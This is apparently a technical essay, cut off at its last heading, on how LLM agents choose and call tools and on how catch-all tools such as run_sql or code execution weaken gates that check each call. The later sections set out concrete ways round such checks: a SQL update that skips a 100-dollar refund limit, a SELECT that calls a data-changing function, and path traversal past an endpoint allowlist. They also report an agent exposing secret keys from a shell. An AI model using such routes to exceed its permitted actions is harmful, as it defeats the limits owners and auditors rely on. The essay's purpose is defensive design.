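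In the travel-booking test, too, every model did better on a record near the end than on the first one. Kate and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, a tendency to make more use of the text a model has read most recently. They also mention that many models encode word order in a way that weakens the connection between two words as the distance between them grows. They didn't test either explanation.

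Often nobody has deliberately chosen the order of a tool list. If the shop's host software puts each new server's tools at the end, connecting a Slack server moves `refund_order` further from the customer's message. With a model like ToolACE-8B, that could reduce accuracy on refunds even if the model never confuses a refund with a Slack message. A developer who tests only one order may get a misleadingly good or bad result, and shuffling the list between runs is an easy way to guard against this. Order probably matters less in current models, since it had little effect on GPT-4o.

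### Tools that look alike

Anthropic gives `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` as an example of a confusing pair, since the names differ by only one word. If a customer's parcel is missing and the shop's agent has to tell the warehouse, it could message either the warehouse manager or the warehouse's channel, and the request doesn't specify which. Shortening the tool list would help only if it removed one of these two tools.

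Microsoft's survey gives 23 examples of tool names related to web search. They include `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web` and `search-web`, which a model can hardly tell apart by name. Microsoft notes that a mix-up may do no harm if the tools behave alike. But the list also contains `search_google_scholar` and `google-play-search`, which, judging by their names, search academic papers and an app store. A model that sends a general question to either will probably get a useless answer.

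The supply of similar tools has grown since that survey of 12,643 tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracted about 1.3 million tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, partly to study how many are redundant.

A model can call the wrong tool just because the tool shares words or a subject with the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports a test of 240 requests in which the tool provided didn't fit and the model should have called nothing. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called `lawsuit_search`. It made 17 such errors, and two models that the researchers had trained on other datasets made 11 and 6. In every case the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. These errors can happen with a short list of tools, but a longer list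 makes it more likely that some tool overlaps with any given request.

Other evidence points to similarity as a cause. According to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that models call functions less accurately when researchers add tools with similar meanings. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), agents use a library of small tools to solve scientific problems. Enlarging the library from 100 to 500 tools did not reliably help, and in some set-ups it made the agents worse. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. That interpretation is plausible, but the agents also had to search the library first, so some of the loss may come from the search rather than the model's choice.

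Even the word order of a tool's name can matter. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends including the service in the name, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`, so that the model can tell similar tools apart. Anthropic found that whether the service came first or last had "non-trivial effects" on its evaluations, and that the better choice depended on the model, but it gives no figures.

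### Poor descriptions

When names are similar, the model has to rely on descriptions, which are often bad. For *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and had a language model compare the tools' descriptions with their code. These are some of the defects it found:

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
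| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No statement of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |
| Parameter without a description | 1,285 |
| Side effects left out | 773 |

The counts are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model, made the judgements. The first row looks especially high. Wang and colleagues put it at 73% of the servers, whereas Microsoft found name collisions for only 775 of its 12,643 tools. Microsoft had already removed duplicate servers, which may explain part of the difference.

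To test whether defective descriptions affect a model's choice, the researchers wrote better and worse versions for tools with identical code. They gave the tools random identifiers so that names couldn't influence the choice, and counted how often GPT-4o mini chose each version across 1,000 requests. Clearly describing what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, and complete ones from 8.4% to 14.3%. Cutting unnecessary text made little difference. A clear purpose mattered most for terse requests such as "Read file", which give the model little other information.

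In a second experiment, the model chose among five real servers that did the same job. After the researchers rewrote one server's description, the model picked it 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

These figures measure how strongly wording steers the choice between tools that could all do the job, so they are not error rates. But if wording can attract most of the calls among equivalent tools, it can presumably also attract calls to the wrong tool. Suppose the courier's server describes its `update_address` as "Change the delivery address of any order", and the shop's own tool is described only as "Update address". A model that picked the courier's tool would be wrong, but its choice would be reasonable given those descriptions.

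### Errors in the arguments

Models that choose tools well can still fill in many parameters wrongly, even when the list of tools is short. GPT-4o chose the right tool 85% of the time in the 10-tool *MCP-Flow* tests by Wang and colleagues, but scored only 56% to 71% for the parameters, depending on the group of requests. ToolACE-8B, a small model specialised in tool use, chose tools about as well as GPT-4o but got only about half of the parameters right.

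Researchers disagree about which kind of error is more common. *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (2025) analysed three models' errors and found that filling in parameters was harder than choosing tools. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), which tests agents on series of related tasks, found the opposite, with tool errors making up at least three quarters of the total for each of its ten agents. The balance probably depends on how complicated a benchmark's tools are and how easily a model can confuse them.

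Anthropic's example of a support-ticket tool shows several ways arguments can go wrong. The tool takes a title, priority, labels, reporter, due date and escalation, but requires only the title. A model can include or omit each of the other five, and the schema accepts all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It has no rule that a critical bug needs an escalation or that a feature request doesn't.

The reporter is an object with an ID, a name and contact details, and the contact details are another object with an email address and a phone number. The model has to choose how much of this to fill in. As with the due date, it also has to guess the format of the ID, because "USR-12345" and "12345" both fit the schema but the ticketing system may recognise only one.

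In Microsoft's survey, the median tool has arguments with a type or description and nothing nested inside them, but one tool's schema goes 20 levels deep. Deep nesting plausibly causes errors, though there is little good evidence on how many. Kate and colleagues studied whether models have more trouble reading a value that is deeply nested in a tool's output. They found no clear trend, but they hadn't controlled for other differences between the test questions.

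Parameter names and values also cause errors. In its advice on writing tools, Anthropic recommends calling a parameter `user_id` instead of `user`, which could mean a name, an email address or an ID. It also found that Claude made fewer mistakes in retrieval tasks when readable names or simple numbers replaced long random identifiers. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to search queries, which made the results worse. The schema could not prevent this because the query was still a valid string.

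*Example calls* in a tool's definition can convey unwritten conventions. Anthropic gives three for the ticket tool. A critical bug report has every field filled in, a feature request has only a title, labels and a reporter, and an internal task has only a title. A model can use these to work out the date format, the form of the IDs and when to escalate. Anthropic reports that such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in its internal testing, which would mean almost two thirds fewer errors.

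That is a large improvement, but Anthropic didn't publish enough detail to judge it. It didn't name the model, describe the tasks, say how many there were, or explain whether "accuracy" means the share of correct arguments or of entirely correct calls. Anthropic was also announcing the feature as a product. The result is encouraging, but developers shouldn't expect the same gain with other tools.

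According to OpenAI's guide, as Microsoft quoted it in 2025, adding examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An MCP server's author doesn't know which model will use the definitions, so examples that help one user's agent could hinder another's. Anthropic suggests up to five examples per tool, which could also make the definitions in a large catalogue considerably longer.

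### How errors add up over a task

The chance of getting a single call right is selection accuracy (*s*) times argument accuracy (*a*). If a task needs *n* calls that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is (*s* × *a*)ⁿ.

| Selection | Arguments | One call right | Five calls right | Ten calls right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 86% | 46% | 21% |

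A difference in accuracy of less than 10 percentage points on one call becomes 32 points over five calls. To complete 90% of five-call tasks without an error, a model would need to get about 98% of its calls right.

The formula can also help decide what to fix first. On Oracle's 124 business tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool about 94% of the time and got the whole call right about 70% of the time, which implies an argument accuracy of about 74%. At those rates, GPT-5 would complete five independent calls without an error 17% of the time. Perfect tool selection would raise that only to about 23%, while perfect arguments would raise it to 73%.

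The formula is often too pessimistic, however, because real calls aren't independent. Errors cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose a model gets every call right in half of its tasks and 71% of calls right in the other half. Its average is 85.5%, the same as in the second row of the table, but it gets through five calls without an error 59% of the time, not the 46% given by the formula. Errors also cluster when one call depends on another. If the shop's agent looks up the wrong order, it will probably refund the wrong order too, so one mistake leads to two wrong calls.

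More importantly, an agent can recover from a failed call. Suppose the same model, which gets 85.5% of calls right, sees an error after half of its failed calls and retries each of those once. Its success rate per call rises to about 92%, and its chance of completing five calls rises from 46% to 65%. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, human volunteers made about one failed call for every two tasks but recovered often enough to succeed at 94% of the tasks.

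Agents seem to recover less reliably from tool-call errors. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long and realistic tasks, found that most models, especially GPT-5, succeeded less often when they made more of these errors. The errors may not have caused all of those failures, since harder tasks probably lead to both more errors and more failures.

To recover from a failed call, an agent also has to find out that it failed. MCP lets a server mark a result as an error, but many servers don't. Microsoft's researchers collected 5,983 results without an error mark, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them, or 59%, as describing errors in their text. The share may be lower in normal use, because the survey often called tools without the login they needed. Some of the messages were useless to an agent trying to work out what to change. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another returned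 an instruction to "retry with 0 or fewer IDs".

### What a gate catches and what it misses

A gate can help a model recover from a bad tool call if it returns the reason for rejecting it. When a model invents a tool called `refund_customer`, the gate can return an error stating that no such tool exists and that the closest match is `refund_order`, and the model can try again. This works only for errors that the gate can detect.

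*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) divides argument errors into missing parameters, invented parameters, wrong types and wrong values. A strict schema check catches the first three, as long as the missing parameter is required, but it misses a wrong value of the right type. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, wrong or made-up values accounted for between 4% and 24% of errors, depending on the agent, while invented parameter names accounted for less than 0.4% of every agent's errors.

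Forcing a model to produce well-formed calls doesn't solve this either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, uses the term "functional hallucination" for a call that has the right structure but does the wrong thing. In one comparison it describes, using requests that need several calls, models made the wrong number of calls more often in a dedicated function-calling mode than when they wrote the calls as ordinary text.

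In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 made no malformed calls, but about 0.7 calls per task still failed when the application tried to run them, for reasons such as a user ID that didn't exist. A schema check would not catch these errors. A gate that checks the application's records could refuse some of these calls in advance, but the application stopped them anyway.

The more serious errors were calls that ran. For every 100 entries that Claude Opus 4 had to change, it wrongly changed about 7 others, compared with fewer than 1 for the human volunteers. All of these wrong changes came from calls with a real tool name and arguments that fitted the schema.

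## Why do developers add catch-all tools?

A *catch-all tool* lets an agent take many different actions, for example by running code or database queries. If the shop gave its support agent a tool that runs any query on its database, that tool could replace `get_order`, `update_address` and most of the other narrow tools the shop might write. A catch-all tool saves money and lets the agent handle requests that nobody planned for, so developers have reasons to add one even when their model works well with a long list of tools.

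### Paying for definitions on every turn

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the host has to resend the tool definitions with each one. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the prompt with all the definitions has 29,964 tokens. A task with 11 rounds of tool calls takes 12 requests, so the host sends about 360,000 prompt tokens in total.

Providers reduce the price of this repetition by caching, which means that they store the processed start of a prompt and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. For Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues give an approximate price ratio of 0.1 to 1 to 6 for cached input, new input and output. If a token of new input costs one unit, the repeated prompt costs:

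29,964 × 1 + 11 × 29,964 × 0.1 ≈ 63,000 units

Without caching, the tool definitions would cost 360,000 units. The model's output averaged 901 tokens per task, which cost about 5,400 units. Even at the discounted price, the tool definitions cost more than eleven times as much as the output.

For the company with 200 narrow tools at 950 tokens each, the same calculation gives about 400,000 units per task. The discount also requires the start of the prompt to stay the same, so the full price can apply again if a server changes its tool list during a task.

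### Requests that no tool covers

Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent which customers bought the same mug in the past month. If no tool looks up customers by product, the agent can't answer. A developer could add one, but next week's question will probably be different. A tool that lets the agent query the database would let it answer both questions.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, gives this as one reason for redesigning its internal data agent, d0. Its developers had been writing a separate function for each business metric. They now let the agent query the company's data warehouse directly, with read-only access.

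Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, had the same problem with the tools it offers customers. It began with a separate MCP server for each product. But its programming interface has more than 2,500 endpoints, the operations that other software can request. Carey writes in *Code Mode* that hand-maintained servers could not keep up. With a generic tool, an agent can use a new product's endpoints without anyone writing new tool definitions.

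A closed list rules out this flexibility on purpose, which is a nuisance when a manager has an unusual sales question.

### Dispatchers, request tools and interpreters

Discussions of generic tools often mix up three designs. A *dispatcher* takes the name and arguments of another listed tool and calls it:

```json
{"name": "call_tool",
 "arguments": {"tool": "refund_order",
               "args": {"order_id": "7731", "amount": 40}}}
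```

A dispatcher saves tokens by keeping most tool definitions out of the model's context, but it doesn't shorten the catalogue. Somebody still has to write `refund_order`, and the model has to find it through a search or an index. A dispatcher also doesn't help with requests that no tool covers.

A *generic request tool* can call any endpoint of a web service. Its arguments are a method (such as GET to read or DELETE to delete), a path and often a body with further data:

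```json
{"name": "api_request",
 "arguments": {"method": "POST",
               "path": "/orders/7731/refunds",
               "body": {"amount": 40}}}
```

The agent can now use endpoints for which nobody wrote a tool, although each call still performs only one operation.

An *interpreter tool* takes a program, query or shell command:

```json
{"name": "run_sql",
 "arguments": {"query": "UPDATE orders SET refund = price WHERE item = 'mug' AND status = 'broken'"}}
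```

The first two calls each refund 40 dollars on one order, while this one records a refund for every broken mug in the database.

### Cloudflare's two tools

Cloudflare combines two of these designs. Its server offers an interpreter tool, `execute`, whose programs can send generic requests to any Cloudflare endpoint. The model can use a second tool, `search`, to find the right endpoint. Each tool takes a single argument, a string of JavaScript code. The server holds an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of every endpoint with its parameters and responses, and the model never has to read all of it.

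Carey gives the example of a user who wants to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm it with traffic. The agent first learns from Cloudflare's documentation that it needs firewall and attack-protection rules. It then makes four calls:

1. It calls `search` with a short program that goes through every path in the OpenAPI document and keeps those about firewalls and sets of rules. The server runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to files, and returns ten operations with a one-line summary of each.
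2. It calls `search` again to look inside one operation's schema. This returns the ten phases at which Cloudflare can apply rules, including `ddos_l7`, the one for this kind of attack.
3. It calls `execute` with a program that requests the sets of rules already active on the website. There are three.
4. It calls `execute` with a program that makes two requests, one for the attack-protection rules and one for the firewall rules.

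The example ends after the agent reads the settings. Carey explains that the agent could also update them in the same program.

Cloudflare compares the size of these definitions with what it would take to give each endpoint its own tool:

| Approach | Tools | Tokens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint, full schemas | 2,594 | 1,170,000 |
| One tool per endpoint, required parameters only | 2,594 | 244,000 |
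| `search` and `execute` | 2 | 1,000 |

Cloudflare's advertised 99.9% token reduction is relative to the first row. Leaving out optional parameters alone would remove almost four fifths of the tokens, but the result would still be too large for a 200,000-token window, and the agent couldn't use those parameters.

A whole task also uses more than the 1,000 tokens, which don't include the programs the model writes or the results it gets back. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server*, a guide for developers who want to copy the design, gives a limit of about 6,000 tokens per response. Four calls could therefore return about 24,000 tokens, though a well-written program returns much less. The design still saves a very large number of tokens, but Cloudflare doesn't report whether agents complete more tasks this way.

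The guide also describes a simpler version with a single `code` tool, whose description contains typed definitions of all the underlying tools. The model can combine those tools in one program, but it still has to read every definition. Cloudflare recommends this for catalogues of a manageable size.

### One program instead of many calls

Programs can also save tokens by keeping the results of tool calls out of the model's context. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked which members of an engineering team exceeded their travel budget. The agent has three tools, which list the team's members, a person's expenses and the budget for each job level. Without a program, the model would have to read 1,000 to 2,000 expense items for a team of 20 people, with 50 to 100 items each, and add them up itself.

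With *programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes a program to do this work. The developer gives Claude a code-execution tool and marks which other tools a program may call. Claude's Python script fetches the team, loops through its members and adds up each member's expenses. The script pauses at each call to `get_expenses`, and the developer's host receives an ordinary tool call with an extra field showing that it came from a script. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the script. Claude receives only what the script prints at the end, which is the names and totals of the two or three people who spent too much.

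Programmatic tool calling saves tokens on results and reduces the number of requests to the model. Each tool is still defined individually, so a gate can check each call, but the catalogue doesn't get any shorter.

Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that the post calls GIA. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, so these gains of three to five points could partly be chance.

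The company expects less benefit for single calls, for small results, and when the model should see the intermediate data. Seeing that data can matter in the company's own travel example, where a script adds up all of a person's expenses and compares the total with the travel limit. If `get_expenses` also returned office supplies, the script would count them as travel, and Claude wouldn't see the items that would reveal the mistake.

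*Beyond Plain MCP* found larger savings in its main test, which used 119 tasks and 42 simulated tools. Three open models did the tasks with ordinary tool calls, and also with a search tool and a tool for running Python scripts:

| Model | Success, ordinary calls | Success, scripts | Tokens, ordinary calls | Tokens, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
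| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's small gain in success could be chance, but the other two gains are clearer. The models that wrote scripts also had fewer definitions to read, so the gains could come from either change or both. When a selection program had cut the list to two or three tools, Qwen completed 82.4% of the tasks with ordinary calls and 98.3% with scripts. For Qwen, then, the improvement seems to have come from writing scripts and not from the shorter list.

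The scripts worked well partly because the researcher had added hand-written notes on what each tool returns. Without these notes, Gemma's success rate fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their results with ordinary calls. Qwen's was still 97.5%. The notes probably help because a script has to process a result before the model has seen it, so the script breaks if the model guesses a field's name wrong. With an ordinary call, the model can read the result and adapt. Many existing tools have no description of what they return, so developers may have to write one before they switch to code.

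*Beyond Plain MCP* used simulated tools, but *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) ran a comparison on ten real MCP servers. According to *Beyond Plain MCP*, that study found savings in tokens and time and a larger attack surface.

### Do models write code better than tool calls?

Cloudflare's original post on the technique, *Code Mode*, argues that models have seen a lot of real code in training but few tool calls, and that those probably came from contrived examples. If so, writing a program should be easier for them than producing a tool call in a special format.

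Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested this with 309 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered once with ordinary calls and once with a Python script that called the same functions. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and their average rose from 78% to 82%. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points. They wrote line breaks as a backslash followed by the letter n, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error.

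A developer can't rely on a model's age to predict how well it handles scripts and has to test the particular model. Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations handle scripts well and older ones don't, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the line-break problem, while the small GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, didn't.

The largest gains also look less impressive next to the other scores. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8% with scripts, but GPT-4o had already scored 81.9% with ordinary calls. The newer model seems to have been unusually weak at ordinary calls on this benchmark, and scripts made up for it. So the results show that most current models do no worse when they write code, but there is weaker evidence that code makes models better at using tools.

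The type of task matters too. On two groups of requests that needed several independent calls, scripts scored 14 points lower on average, partly because of the three models with the line-break problem. On chains of at least 12 dependent calls, they scored about 19 points higher. However, the functions in this test returned no real data, and the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. A real chain of calls usually depends on information that the model can't work out, such as the price of an order.

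Scripts have a clearer advantage when a task repeats the same action many times. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out ordinary calls when it needed to make about 70 at once, but its scripts made all 100 calls in the largest test.

### Vercel's experiment and the case against it

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025) is the best-known account of a team removing its tools. Vercel's d0 agent answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. The old version had 17 tools, including `SearchCatalog`, `GenerateAnalysisPlan` and `SyntaxValidator`. The new version has one tool that runs shell commands, which the agent uses to read files describing the data, and another that runs database queries. The post describes a single tool, but its sample code lists both.

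Vercel tested the two versions on five questions. The old agent answered four correctly and the new one answered all five. The average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and token use fell by more than a third. With only five questions, one more correct answer is very weak evidence of better accuracy. The step counts are also odd, because the old agent reportedly averaged 12 steps per question, or 60 in total, yet took 100 on its worst question alone.

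Vercel also wasn't giving up a closed list, because its old agent could already run database queries through `ExecuteSQL`, and most of the other tools helped it plan and check those queries. The agent had 17 tools, below OpenAI's suggested maximum of 20, so the length of the list probably wasn't the main problem. Vercel says the tools got in the way of a model that could read the documentation for itself, and that letting it do so worked only because the documentation was already good.

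A month later, Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, reported a less favourable test of shell access. Goyal runs Braintrust, a company that makes software for evaluating AI systems. His agents answered questions about issues and code changes on GitHub, such as how many open issues mention security:

| Agent's tools | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 100% | $0.51 | 45 s |
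| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 s |
| Shell commands | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 s |

Some of the gap came from faults in the test. Shell commands timed out because the software was slow with 68,000 files, and five of the expected answers needed correcting. Goyal writes that the gap narrowed significantly after repairs, but gives no new figures. An agent with both database queries and a shell was the most reliable because it checked its query results against the files, though it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with queries alone. Vercel also published these results on its own blog, under the names of Goyal and Andrew Qu, who had written the post about removing tools.

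Goyal's test shows that the interpreter should suit the data. It isn't evidence for narrow tools, since a database query is also an argument to an interpreter tool.

dbt Labs does argue for more restricted tools. It sells a *semantic layer*, a set of agreed definitions of metrics such as revenue. The model picks from these definitions, and ordinary software turns its choice into a database query. dbt Labs reports accuracy at or near 100% for questions that the definitions cover, and recommends this approach where accuracy is critical. For one-off analyses and smaller datasets, it recommends letting the model write its own queries. The company has a commercial interest in the first recommendation, and a model could still choose the wrong metric, but the division makes sense. Narrow tools suit questions that come up often enough for someone to define them in advance.

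Other objections are about the work needed to run code safely. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* points out that developers have to trust the sandbox, which may require audits or manual reviews in regulated settings. It recommends ordinary tool calls for a simple chatbot that only reads a configuration file.

### How common generic tools are

Generic tools already appear in public MCP servers. In Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers, 11 have a tool named `execute_query` and 8 have one named `execute_command`, and both names are among the ten that the most servers share. These are only about 1% of the servers, but the survey counts exact matches, so the figures exclude tools with names such as `run_sql` or `shell`. The survey also doesn't report what the tools do. An `execute_query` tool might accept any database query or only ones that read data.

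Users often connect such a server alongside others with narrow tools, so the catch-all tool makes the list longer. Microsoft describes this problem with Magentic-One, its system of cooperating agents, which can already use a web browser and a command line. If a developer adds the GitHub server, the system has three ways to do the same job and has to choose between them each time. It can also lose track of its work, since switching code branches in the browser doesn't switch them on the command line.

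## What can a checker no longer verify once a catch-all tool exists?

A gate can enforce limits on a closed list because each tool does one kind of thing. If a developer adds a tool that can do almost anything, those limits can stop working, even though the narrow tools and their rules stay exactly as they were. The argument runs as follows:

1. A gate on a closed list decides by a tool's name and its typed arguments.
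2. The single argument of an interpreter tool is a piece of code, which can express any action that the tool's credentials (its logins and access keys) allow.
3. So when the gate approves an interpreter tool's name and finds that the argument is a string, it has learned almost nothing about what the call will do.

This assumes that the gate can't determine what the code does and that no other check follows the gate. For some catch-all tools, one or both assumptions are false.

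### Adding `run_sql` to the support agent

Suppose the shop gives its support agent `run_sql` to answer the manager's questions about sales. The tool uses the shop software's database login, which can read and change every table. The shop's payment software pays out every refund recorded in the `orders` table.

If the model calls `refund_order` with an amount of 250 dollars, the gate refuses. But the model can also call `run_sql` with this query:

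```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund = 250 WHERE id = '7731'
```

The call passes all three of the gate's checks. `run_sql` is on the list, its argument is a string, and the shop has attached no condition to it. The gate doesn't apply the 100-dollar limit, because that limit belongs to `refund_order`. The agent can also get around the list of names, because the gate refuses a call to `delete_customer` but accepts a query that deletes the customer's row.

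What a gate permits overall is the union of what it permits through each tool. If P(*t*) is the set of actions that the gate allows through tool *t*, then the agent can take any action in

P(`get_order`) ∪ P(`refund_order`) ∪ P(`update_address`) ∪ P(`run_sql`)

With this login, the last set covers every possible change to the database, so the limits on the other three no longer protect the database. A manager used to be able to see from the list that the agent could refund at most 100 dollars at a time. Now the manager would have to find out what the database login permits.

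For some businesses this is a problem even if the agent never misbehaves. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that verify the identity of people applying for consumer credit. The agents' tools at first had much broader permissions than any single case required. Nobody had abused these permissions, but the company's access reviews still flagged them because no job role justified them. Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated company has to show an auditor that its agent *could not* have exceeded its mandate, which a log of good behaviour doesn't show.

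### Can the gate read the code?

A developer might try to restore the limit by having the gate inspect each query, but simple rules are easy to get around. For example, the gate might accept only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. Some databases let a `SELECT` query call a stored function that changes data, so `SELECT pay_refund('7731', 250)` could still pay the refund.

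The query that refunds every broken mug is even harder to check. It sets each refund to the item's price, so its text contains neither the amounts nor the number of orders. The gate, and anyone who reads the log afterwards, would have to check the database to determine whether the query refunds 40 dollars or 40,000. With `refund_order`, an accountant can add up the amounts in the logged calls.

Trying the query out works better. Many databases can make a change provisionally and then undo it, so a gate could run the query, compare the changed rows with the shop's limits, and keep the changes only if they pass. But this requires a system that can undo its actions, so it wouldn't work for a shell command that sends an email.

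Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a checker that correctly predicts for every program whether it will do some particular thing. A gate can work without that ability by refusing any program it can't analyse, but the more it refuses, the less useful the tool becomes. If the shop accepts only a dozen query templates, with blanks for order numbers and amounts, it has in effect written a dozen narrow tools.

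### Dispatchers and request tools

A gate can check a call made through a dispatcher as fully as a direct call. When the model calls `call_tool` with the name `refund_order` and an amount of 250, the gate can read the inner name, look up that tool's schema and conditions, and refuse the call if it doesn't meet them. The developer has to write this extra step, because the dispatcher's own schema requires only a name and some set of arguments. A gate that checks only the outer call would approve any call that includes both.

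With a generic request tool, the gate can match the method and path of each request against a list of permitted endpoints:

| Method and path | Condition |
|---|---|
| GET `/orders/{id}` | The order belongs to the customer in the conversation |
| POST `/orders/{id}/refunds` | The amount in the body is at most 100 |
| PUT `/orders/{id}/address` | The order has not shipped |

This is a closed list with endpoints in place of tool names. The agent can no longer use endpoints that nobody thought of, but the shop still saves the tokens that separate tool definitions would take up. The gate has to simplify paths before comparing them, because a path such as `/orders/7731/../../customers/5` may lead to a customer's record although it begins like a path to an order. Some services accept a whole query in the body of a request to a single endpoint, and the gate then has the same problem as with `run_sql`.

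### Moving the check behind the tool

Defenders of interpreter tools reasonably reply that the agent can run any code as long as something else checks the code's effects on the outside world, so the check doesn't have to happen at the tool call itself.

Cloudflare promotes model-written code but tells developers that "Code execution does not replace authorization." Its sandbox blocks direct network connections by default, so the code can reach other systems only through the developer's existing tools or a request function the developer supplies. Cloudflare tells developers to enforce permissions in those tools and that function, before anything takes effect.

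The shop could put its three narrow tools behind a single `code` tool in this way. The model might then write:

```js
async () => {
  for (const id of ["7731", "7802"]) {
    await codemode.refund_order({ order_id: id, amount: 250 });
  }
}
```

The gate in front of the `code` tool receives one string and can check little about it. But each `refund_order` call inside the program goes through the shop's own code for that tool, which can refuse the 250-dollar refund. The closed list of tools still exists, but it applies to the calls the program makes. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling has a similar effect, since the host receives each call that a script makes.

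A developer can also get this wrong while following the documentation. In Cloudflare's sample code for large APIs, the request function checks only that the path starts with a slash, then forwards the request with the user's access token, whatever the method. The program can't steal the token, which stays outside the sandbox, but it can do anything the token permits. The same page tells developers to add their own authorization, but someone who copies the sample without reading that far would have only the API's own checks on individual operations.

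For `run_sql`, the natural place for an inner check is the database. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks, gives the example of a product-recommendation agent whose login should let it read the products table but not access other tables or change anything. If the shop's agent had a login like that, the 250-dollar query would fail however the model phrased it.

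The 100-dollar limit is harder to enforce, because permissions on a table typically determine who may change a column and don't include rules such as a maximum amount for refunds by the agent. The shop could reimplement `refund_order` in a different language, as a stored procedure that takes an order number and an amount, checks the limit and records the refund. It would then let the agent's login call that procedure but not edit the refund column directly.

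So the reply succeeds, but the developer still has to decide which actions the agent may take and list them. The catch-all tool saves only the space that list would take up in the model's context.

Inner checks also work only if the program can't get around them. The safety proof by Guda and colleagues explicitly requires that the agent reach outside services only through the layer that checks tool calls. Cloudflare's sandbox is built to meet this condition, but a shell on a developer's laptop usually doesn't, because it comes with a network connection, the developer's files and often several access keys.

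A small experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) shows that an agent's security can depend heavily on what it can access. Goel, who works at Microsoft, gave a GPT-5.1 agent a shell in an environment that also held secret keys. The agent exposed secrets in all ten runs. After Goel removed the keys, it exposed none in ten runs, and it completed the task every time in both setups. Ten runs per setup with one model can't show how common such leaks are.

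### What checks behind the tool can miss

An inner check can recover control over each call that leaves the sandbox, but it is less effective at controlling the combined effect of many calls. A program that refunds 40 dollars on each of 500 orders pays out 20,000 dollars, even though no single refund exceeds the 100-dollar limit. The shop can also cap the daily total, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

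Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents do. They argue that a system should authorize each specific action at the moment of the call, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start. But they name limits on aggregate effects as one of the two main problems that existing systems haven't solved.

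Goel describes a related risk, in which individually harmless calls form a harmful chain. An agent might read a file, process its contents and write the result to another file. An attacker who controls the first file may be able to decide what the agent writes. To catch this, a checker would need to know where the data came from and why the agent is writing it.

Narrow tools have this weakness too. The three 90-dollar refunds on one order were all ordinary calls to `refund_order`. Programs make it worse mainly because a loop can finish 500 refunds before the model or a person has looked at the first result. But someone who reads the program before it runs can see the whole loop, whereas a gate checking the first of 500 separate calls has only that call to check.

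Human approval becomes harder to arrange. Suppose a manager has to approve every refund above 50 dollars. With `refund_order`, the host can pause the call and show the manager the order and the amount. With a `code` tool, the manager would have to approve a program instead. Cloudflare's software has no built-in way to hold individual calls inside a program for approval, so the shop would have to build that into the refund code.

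The inner system may also lack information that the gate has. The host identifies the customer in each conversation, so the gate can check that an order belongs to that person. If the agent always uses the same database login, the database can't distinguish one conversation from another. A read-only login would prevent `run_sql` from paying refunds, but the agent could still look up a stranger's address and reveal it in a reply. OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the current user's permissions, which would solve this if the shop's database can distinguish between customers.

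### Do models use the broader tool when a narrow one would do?

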